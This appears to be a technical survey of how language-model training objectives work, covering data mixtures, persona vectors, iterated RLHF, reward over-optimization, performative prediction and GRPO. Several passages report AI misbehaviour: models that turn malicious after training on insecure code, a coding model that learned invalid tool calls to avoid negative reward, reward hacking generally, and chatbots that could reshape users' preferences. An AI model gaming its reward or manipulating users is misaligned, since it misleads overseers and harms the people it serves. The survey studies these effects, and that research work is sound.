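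More context usually reduces the effect of the weights. If the same token can recur with the same probabilities each time, one appearance raises the odds in favour of the first source from 3:1 to 27:1, and the best prediction of the token's probability next time is 0.87. With the weights reversed, it is 0.70. After three appearances, both predictions round to 0.90. The weights work like a prior belief about where a text comes from, so they matter most at the start of a document and wherever the context gives little evidence of the source.

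### Which distinctions training preserves

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a general version of this. The setting has a number of possible states of the world, which could include the source of a text or whether its narrator is lying. Each state gives the next token its own probabilities in each context. If a model treats some states alike, the best it can do is predict their weighted average, and the lowest loss it can reach is

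$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathrm{E}_{c}\left[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}_x(c)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the next token, $C$ the context and $W$ the state. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the predictor were given the state. The rest is the loss added by treating states alike. For each group $x$ of states treated alike, $\pi_x$ is the group's probability, and $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ (a Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the states' next-token probabilities lie from the group's average in context $c$. If only two tokens are possible in the example above, a predictor given the source would have a loss of 0.325. Treating the sources alike adds 0.286, for a total of 0.611.

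A model can group states together without raising the loss only if the states in each group have the same next-token probabilities in practically every context that occurs in training. So keeping a distinction lowers the loss only if some of the training text depends on it, and adding new kinds of text can make more distinctions useful. If training never depends on a distinction, as with doors and red things for the maze agent from Hubinger and colleagues, a model can drop it or keep it without affecting the loss, which doesn't penalize superfluous knowledge. Dalla Riva shows that the simplest model with the lowest loss keeps exactly the distinctions that the training text supports, but the preference for simplicity has to come from something other than the loss.

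When a model's capacity is limited, the mixture weights determine what it learns at all. Suppose a model has room for only one of two distinctions, each of which lowers the loss by 0.286 on the text where it matters. If the first matters in 10% of the text and the second in 2%, learning the first lowers the average loss by about 0.029 and learning the second lowers it by about 0.006. Training therefore favours the first, but would favour the second if a developer swapped the shares.

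Real mixes show trade-offs of roughly this kind. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on two deliberately lopsided mixes, each with the same 100 billion tokens as the final one:

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
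| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Limited capacity may not be the only cause of the trade-off. With a fixed token budget, training more on one source leaves fewer tokens for the others, and a source with zero weight contributes nothing to the loss. The trade-off is also lopsided. Removing mathematics and code barely improved scores on the question tests, so the final mix lost little there by including them.

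Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small models, using languages as the states of the world and translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto* as the text. In exact calculations on held-out passages from *Alice* and the *Manifesto*, the number of groups that the text distinguished grew from one to two, three and then five as the set of contexts expanded. The excess loss matched the formula every time, as it had to, because the formula is an identity. The match therefore confirms the calculation but provides no evidence about gradient descent.

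Experiments with small trained networks are more informative on that point. Dalla Riva reports that they support two predictions about how models fail. Pressure towards simplicity should remove the distinctions that reduce loss the least, and a model that is optimal on its training text can still do badly on text that requires finer distinctions. Dalla Riva presents these networks as laboratory organisms, not as models of frontier systems. The theorem also describes the best attainable loss, not what a real training run will find.

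The theory also treats the text as given, but Dalla Riva points out that this holds only at a single moment, because models now generate some of the text that later models learn from. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic make up about 57% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, and OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, generated the exercises in the long-document phase. Next-token prediction passes the test of independence from the learner within one training run, because the right answer for each token doesn't depend on what the model currently predicts. It passes less clearly from one generation of models to the next.

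### How developers tune the mix

The next-token loss doesn't determine how much weight each data source should get. If developers picked the mix with the lowest average loss, they could end up with mostly repetitive text that any model predicts easily. They need some other target, and methods differ in which one they use.

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the worst case to set the mixture. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) describes how the method trains a small proxy model, compares its loss on each source with that of a reference model, and shifts weight towards the sources where the proxy is furthest behind. The average of the weights over the run becomes the mixture for a larger model. Comparing with a reference keeps a source from gaining weight merely because its text is hard for any model to predict.

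Because DoReMi targets the worst case, it can favor a mix with a worse average. Suppose one mix leaves two sources 0.1 and 0.5 behind the reference, and another leaves both 0.35 behind. The first has the better average, 0.30 against 0.35, but DoReMi's target favors the second because its largest gap is smaller. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, noisy losses can also make the weights swing widely, and finding a stable mix may take a large part of the training text.

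The developers of Olmo 3 used test scores as their target instead. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Olmix*. They train a "swarm" of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens from a different mix, and recommend at least 75 such models for 24 topics. They measure how well each model predicts the correct answers to 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense knowledge. For each test, they fit a curve that predicts the score from the mix, then search for the mix with the best predicted average. The ranking of mixes at this size has a correlation of about 0.9 with the ranking at a billion parameters. The correlation is much lower when the small models have only a million parameters.

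The search has two further constraints. The first limits how often text from any source can repeat. When the team relaxed this limit, the share of software text rose and the share of literature fell, so literature's earlier share was partly due to a shortage of software text. The second penalizes mixes that move away from the text's natural proportions. Without this penalty, the search found mixes with better predicted scores, but larger models trained on those mixes did worse. The predictions were unreliable far from the data they were based on, which is the same kind of problem that InstructGPT's drift penalty addressed.

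In a trial with 64 sources, billion-parameter models trained on the tuned mix scored about 12% better than models trained on the natural proportions, and they reached the same final performance in about a third of the training steps. For Olmo 3's web text, tuning improved the average score but slightly worsened results on 13 of 54 tests.

The average over tests is itself weighted. Chen and colleagues count each subject of a large exam and each programming language as a separate test, so a benchmark with many parts counts many times. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced the tests with sets that emphasized questions, mathematics or coding, each set produced a mix that favoured the corresponding skill. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* uses a different target instead of a test average, tuning the mix so that the trained model's predictions come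 closer to those of a model the developer has picked.

Pretraining therefore has two nested objectives. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the data mix, and developers adjust the mix to improve something else. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes most tuning methods as approximations to this two-level problem, which usually takes too much compute to solve directly. A single run with a fixed mix still has a well-defined loss, but "next-token prediction" alone doesn't explain why a model might learn Python better than poetry.

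### Many authors with many aims

The sources also differ in what their writers wanted, which a table of each source's share of the data doesn't show. Web text includes sales copy and complaints from people who bought the product. To predict both, a model has to represent what a seller and an angry customer each want, and infer from context which one is writing.

Next-token prediction rewards modelling many goals but doesn't reward a model for having goals of its own. A goal that distorted the model's predictions would raise the loss, but one that never affected a prediction on the training text would leave the loss unchanged, so next-token prediction can't rule it out.

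*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. The pretrained-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having him write a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depended on both his wish for the job and her ignorance of it.

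Their best evidence comes from surprising side effects of fine-tuning. Models trained to insert unrequested security flaws into code later expressed a desire to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. The account explains both results, because an author who secretly inserts flaws is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is probably just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also began a response from Claude Opus 4 with words about keeping a secret goal, and the model filled in making paperclips as the goal. That goal is a cliché of stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that any training after pretraining rewarded it.

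On this account, the proportions of a data mix can affect an assistant's apparent goals as well as its skills. A short prompt doesn't establish who is writing, just as the ambiguous phrase didn't establish its source, so the balance of characters in the training text should influence which one the model simulates. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that fits this account. More pretraining text about badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, and more text about well-behaved AI made it behave better.

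Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked more directly in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using 17 of Olmo 3's published checkpoints. They prompted each checkpoint to write as a character with some trait, such as cruelty, and as one with the opposite trait. Subtracting the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first gives a direction, and adding that direction to the activity should strengthen the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions still worked on the fully trained assistant.

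The traits emerged at different times. The direction for "evil" reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The directions also kept changing. The earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. So pretraining supplies material for characters that later training can suppress or amplify, but this doesn't imply that the model holds any of those characters' goals.

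Critics doubt how much the other evidence supports the account. In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter reasoned, so the account would also have fitted if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly. A reply argued that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the account could not so easily have explained the opposite of other results, such as a model trained to use outdated bird names answering as though it were the 19th century. The commenter conceded that the bird-name result was harder to explain away but still disputed the insecure-code result, and asked for predictions made in advance. That request seems fair, because an account that can supply a character to fit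 any outcome would explain nothing.

The post *RL creates split personas* raises a different objection, about what happens after pretraining. It accepts that later training strengthens the Assistant but argues that reinforcement learning then makes the character depend on the context. If cheating earns reward in some difficult coding tasks, training pushes the model towards cheating in general and towards cheating in tasks like those. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general push, but part of the specific one remains. This process favours a consistent character only if consistency itself earns reward. The post offers no new experiments, and its author calls the idea far from proven.

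Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether the network could have goals that belong to no character. If the split-persona argument is right, an assistant could pursue one set of aims in conversation and another in long programming tasks, and no single goal would describe what it aims for.

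## Repeated rounds of human feedback: a reward model that moves with the policy

InstructGPT's reward model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Many developers instead pause training periodically, ask people to judge the policy's current answers, and fit a new reward model to those judgments. The reward then depends on the policy, because the policy wrote the answers that people judged.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected fresh comparisons from crowdworkers and updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week. They called this "iterated online RLHF", where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta developed the five versions of *Llama 2* in a similar way, using each new batch of comparisons to improve the reward model. The best sampling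 temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, also changed from version to version.

Meta has since published a much fuller account of a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers wanted people to use the model more often and for longer, and seven of the eight versions they released after launch improved on the version before.

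### One round of the loop

A round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. People choose the better answer.
3. The team fits a new reward model, usually to the new comparisons together with the old ones.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well on the new reward model.
5. The team chooses the model that the next round will start from, and the reference model from which the drift penalty will measure distance.

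The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. A score of 3 from this month's reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a 3 from last month's.

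Teams differ most on the last step. Anthropic trained a new policy in every round instead of continuing with the old one. In CharacterFlywheel, the reference model is a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints. Penalizing divergence from such a reference discourages the policy from moving far from its recent versions but allows a large total drift over many rounds.

Bai and colleagues adopted the loop because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. They had split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy with one reward model while checking its answers with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The team blamed this on the comparisons containing too few very good answers, and a better policy could supply more of them. Since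 reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected data from several versions at once.

To check that the gain didn't come from extra data alone, they trained two policies on about the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of models' best answers as selected by a reward model, and 15,000 comparisons of answers from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

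### Over-optimizing a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when nobody refits the reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which were set aside for testing. They fitted "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores while tracking its gold score.

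The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point. That divergence is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's drift penalty. The constant $a$ reflects the early gains, and $b$ reflects how much the proxy's errors lower the gold score far from the start. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the slope is zero. At about 2.7 times that distance, the formula returns the gold score to its starting value, so continued training can undo the whole improvement.

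Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. More comparisons also helped, but reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy didn't over-optimize sooner. A drift penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

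The problem also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The effect of the number of comparisons is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied it without finding an explicit law.

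### Refitting as a remedy

Gao and colleagues also worked out what refitting should achieve. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\log k$$

A second round adds $0.69\,bd$, but a fourth adds only $0.29\,bd$. Refitting does not reduce the errors that $a$ captures, such as random noise in the proxy's scores.

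In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million. After a single round of training, the policy's gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the same point each time stayed above that level even at high divergence. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained with every method they tried. Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked best, ahead of using only the newest comparisons or averaging several reward models.

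The starting point of each round also mattered, and returning to the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. Gao's formula does assume that each round continues from the last, but it assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough for damage to build up before they switched to the new reward model.

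Version 12 of Meta's chat model shows the same failure with real users. A reward model fitted to user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, fitted to internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply, so the team changed its annotation guidelines and data, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

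Some developers have shortened the loop to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed how it handled rewards both times.

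Other researchers automate such repairs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks for new ways the policy is gaming its reward and writes a penalty for each, and the system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model on a video generator's current output. Neither method guarantees that the policy and reward model will settle on good behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they reach a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

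### What changes between rounds

The estimate of what people want, the data behind that estimate, and people's wants themselves can all change from one round to the next. If the developer aims to satisfy people, the target changes only when people's wants change. Otherwise, the reward changes because the developer is measuring the same target better or on different answers.

The estimate clearly moves, since fitting a new reward model is the point of each round. The data move too. Anthropic's final reward model picked the answer people preferred in 74% of comparisons from early models, but in only 67% of those from online policies, whose answers were better and harder to tell apart. Meta's figures show how quickly an estimate goes out of date. Each row below is a reward model fitted to all comparisons up to that date in 2024, and each column gives its accuracy on one batch of existing conversations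 that annotators judged:

| Fitted up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a reward model was often not much better than chance on the next batch. But the December model did well on every batch, including the oldest. One model would have had trouble fitting both the old and new verdicts if annotators had reversed their opinions during the autumn, so the table suggests that the questions changed more than the annotators' standard did. Nie and colleagues attribute this consistency to their decision to keep the annotation guidelines mostly constant.

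The evidence that people's preferences change is more indirect. Gao, Wolf and their colleagues couldn't observe such a change because their gold models were fixed. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also assumes fixed preferences in its theory of repeated rounds. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing human labellers' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite experiments in which a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions on the topic they were writing about.

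But labellers can change their answers without changing what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To show that a chatbot had changed what its labellers want, researchers would have to follow the same people through several rounds and separate lasting changes from this kind of noise.

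### When the target responds to the learner

The mathematics of such targets comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. If $D(\theta)$ is the data that arise when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, the model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

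$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining takes the data from the current model as given and finds the parameters that fit them best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

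Suppose $\theta$ is the average number of emojis in a chatbot's replies, and people who are used to $\theta$ emojis want $1 + 0.5\theta$. The loss is the squared gap between what they get and what they want. The policy starts at 0, and the first round moves it to 1. People now want 1.5, so the second round moves it to 1.5, and the third moves it to 1.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to 2, where people want exactly what they get.

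The sequence settles because tastes move only half as far as the policy. If people wanted $1 + 1.5\theta$, the policy would go to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < m/s$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move for a given change in the parameters, $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $s$ limits how fast its slope changes. In the emoji example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $m/s$ is 1.

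Without that condition, retraining may cycle. In one of their examples, the right answer is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No fixed objective could improve at every step of a cycle, because when the model returns to an earlier state, its score on that objective returns to its earlier value too.

Even a process that settles need not settle at the best point. In the emoji example, 2 happens to have the lowest performative risk as well. But suppose each emoji that people have come to want also costs them 0.2, perhaps in time spent decorating their own messages. The total loss is then

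$$(1 - 0.5\theta)^2 + 0.2\,(1 + 0.5\theta)$$

which is 0.40 at the stable point and reaches its minimum of 0.39 at $\theta = 1.8$. Retraining still ends at 2. In each round it treats people's tastes as given, so the extra cost is a constant that doesn't affect the choice. A policy placed at 1.8 would move to 1.9 in the next round, away from the optimum. Someone could write down $(\theta-2)^2$ afterwards and call it the objective, but that would only record where the process stopped.

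Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together if the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases with a stronger response, in which retraining converges to a unique stable point that has the highest possible performative risk. Selection similarly brought Sacks's population to a stable equilibrium at a fitness minimum.

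*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to policies that alter both their rewards and how their environment reacts to their actions. In its simplest example, a policy chooses action A with probability $\theta$ and otherwise action B. At one of the response strengths the paper allows, A pays $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and B pays $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. A policy that always chooses B earns 0.5 and is stable, because A would pay the same. Choosing A a quarter of the time would earn 0.525 on average. But A then pays 0.45 and B pays 0.55, so a learner that takes those rewards as given will shift to B until it always chooses B and earns only 0.5, much as the bushes that evolved trunks lost fruit.

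Most later work in this field also looks for stable policies, although *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimum. When the environment consists of people, the optimum isn't obviously the better aim, as Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin more predictable.

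A chatbot could lower its performative risk in the same way, by making people easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training that assumes fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change and finds that each either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

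Wei and colleagues model tastes and outputs that change together over many rounds. Users pick a favourite from several outputs, the next model learns from the picks, and the users' tastes drift towards what it produces. If the model learns only from the picks, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely. Small advantages compound quickly, so if one style is 1.2 times as likely as its rival to survive each round, even odds become 38 to 1 after 20 rounds. Mixing enough fixed reference data into every round leads instead to a single equilibrium, whatever the starting point. Wei and colleagues assume that tastes drift and work out what would follow, but they don't measure how strong the drift is among real users.

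### The five tests, and a species that changes its surroundings

Within each round, the loop gives every answer one number, which is as much a mixture as InstructGPT's reward was. Numbers from different rounds don't share a scale. Meta judged each version mainly by how often people or reward models preferred it to its predecessor, and by live tests against the version then in use. Both measures are relative, like fitness in the Price equation. Selection also involved more than one process, because the team chose which checkpoints to release and changed the questions it put to annotators.

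The reward also fails the tests of constancy and independence from the learner, since the same answer can score differently after the policy has generated new data. If people's wants stay the same, this failure is milder than frequency-dependent selection, because the scores change as the reward model learns about a standard that doesn't depend on the policy. "Satisfy these labellers" is then a fixed objective, but only in the same general sense as "leave more copies of your genes".

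The closest biological parallel is a species that alters the environment that selects it. Beavers build dams, and the ponds behind the dams favour beavers that do well in ponds. Similarly, a policy produces the outputs that labellers compare, and those comparisons shape its successor's reward. Unlike a pond, a reward model is an estimate of what labellers want, so it can be wrong and new comparisons can correct it. Developers can also go back to an earlier policy or keep old comparisons in the data, as Wolf and colleagues did with good results, whereas natural selection has to continue from the current population. These advantages depend on people's preferences not shifting with the policy. If the chatbot changes users' tastes, a more accurate reward model only tracks the change more closely.

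## Reinforcement learning across many environments with checkable rewards

If a mathematics problem has a known solution, or a programming task comes with tests, a program can score answers without a reward model. Developers call this score a verifiable reward. The same answer gets the same score however much the policy has changed. This avoids the main complication of repeated human feedback, where the reward depended on which answers the policy had already produced.

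This kind of training became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on curated examples of reasoning and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* describes the core idea as learning from responses that a program can verify, as in mathematics and code. Such training looks much more like Sotala's picture classifier than RLHF does. But DeepSeek's algorithm rescales every reward before using it, and newer models train on many different checks at once.

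### How GRPO scores an answer

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its basic version has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example 8 or 16 of them.
2. A check gives each answer a reward $R_i$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

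$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

4. Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if $A_i$, the answer's advantage, is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The size of the push is proportional to $A_i$.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Once the policy has improved and six of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

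An advantage is relative to an average, like fitness in the Price equation. The advantages in every group sum to zero, as the length terms in NVIDIA's recipe do, so their average can't measure progress.

The resemblance to fitness is limited, though. Unlike a tall plant, which takes light from its neighbours, a right answer doesn't make the others wrong. All eight can be right, and the share of right answers is an absolute measure that can rise throughout training.

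### The fixed function behind the changing weights

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what GRPO maximizes when rewards are simply right or wrong. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt, which is the probability that a fresh answer is right. The standard deviation of the reward is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, dividing by it gives an average update of

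$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

The left side is the direction that raises the success rate, multiplied by a factor that depends on $p$. The right side is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises from 0 for a policy that always fails to about 3.14 for one that always succeeds. GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of this function over the prompts. The function stays the same even though the advantage of a given answer changes as the policy improves.

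The result doesn't depend on groups being large. Davis and Recht give a formula for any group size, and each size has its own fixed function. The formula implies these multipliers:

| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.7 |

The last row differs so much because, at a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer and have no effect.

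Other algorithms optimize other functions of $p$. The older REINFORCE algorithm, in its simplest form, optimizes the success rate itself, and fine-tuning only on the policy's correct answers optimizes roughly its logarithm. The choice can matter if the policy can't succeed on every problem. Suppose one policy solves two problems with success rates of 50% and 1%, and another solves them with 40% and 10%. The first has the higher average success rate, at 25.5% against 25%, but the second has the higher average under GRPO's function, at 1.01 against 0.89.

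A policy that always succeeds gets the top score under all these functions, so Davis and Recht regard the choice among them as superfluous for a model expressive enough to always succeed. They say they don't know why the arcsine would be a good choice, and see no reason to prefer anything to the plain success rate. DeepSeek has in effect moved to the plain rate, since *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its spread.

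The division does more damage when chance affects the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models extremely overconfident when predicting the probabilities of random outcomes. Without the division, the models were well calibrated.

A score that depends on rivals can still come from a stable objective, so the changing advantages in GRPO don't show that the objective has changed. Frequency-dependent selection is different because the payoff itself changes, as it does when a plant's neighbours grow taller.

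### What the environments reward

The analysis so far covers one set of prompts with one kind of check. Developers now combine many environments, where an environment is a set of tasks with its own tools and scoring rule. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is unusually well documented. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists the following tasks for its smallest model:

| Tasks | Number | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
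| Competition mathematics | 121,000 | The right answer |
| Competition programming | 22,000 | Passing up to 50 tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 135,000 | The right option |
| Output in a required format | 9,000 | An exact match with the format |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 46,000 | Meeting the constraints |
| Subtle instructions in long conversations | 3,000 | A judge model's approval |
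| Questions about several documents | 12,000 | A judge model's approval |
| Office tasks with 26 tools | 690 | The right final state of five databases |
| Banking customer service | about 1,000 | The right final state of a database |

In the format tasks, the policy has to summarize a document as structured data. For simplicity, NVIDIA did not score the summary's content, so a summary with every fact wrong gets the same reward as an accurate one if both are in a valid format.

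*Nemotron 3 Super* describes the next model in the family, which trained on 21 environments and 37 datasets. NVIDIA added formal proofs, work in a computer terminal and two safety environments, one to discourage needless refusals and one to discourage giving in to prompts written to get around safety training. NVIDIA also used a reward model fitted to human preferences throughout this stage, so even "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" included a learned judge. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 answers each, or about 12 prompts per environment if divided evenly.

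DeepSeek built many of its environments automatically. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 24,667 software tasks, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks that involve running code, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments. In one of the general tasks, the agent plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the limit on meal spending depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets these constraints is hard, but a short program can check one. The rewards for reasoning and agent tasks also included a penalty for length and a bonus for sticking to one language. For general requests, a judge model scored responses using a separate rubric for each prompt.

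### Curricula that change the objective

A prompt that the policy always solves or always fails gives GRPO no learning signal, so developers try to choose prompts of intermediate difficulty. NVIDIA measured how often the fine-tuned Nano model solved each task and removed the tasks it always solved. Every batch had a fixed ratio of domains. Within each domain, the team sampled tasks around a target pass rate that fell steadily during training, so the problems became harder. When progress levelled off, the team measured the pass rates again with the best checkpoint and built a new curriculum. When the team tested random sampling with the same domain ratios, it favoured easy tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones effectively.

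Davis and Recht's result assumes a fixed set of prompts. Removing some prompts once, before training, leaves a smaller set that is also fixed. DeepSeek removed the synthetic tasks that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which is consistent with the assumption if the company applied this filter only once.

Changing the curriculum during training changes the function that training maximizes. Suppose training samples an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, then later swaps these proportions. One policy solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time, while another solves them 70% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO's function, the first policy scores higher early on, with 2.34 against 1.94, but the second scores higher later, with 1.61 against 1.08. The ranking reverses even though the problems and checks stay the same, as the fitness ranking of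 light and dark moths did when soot covered the trees.

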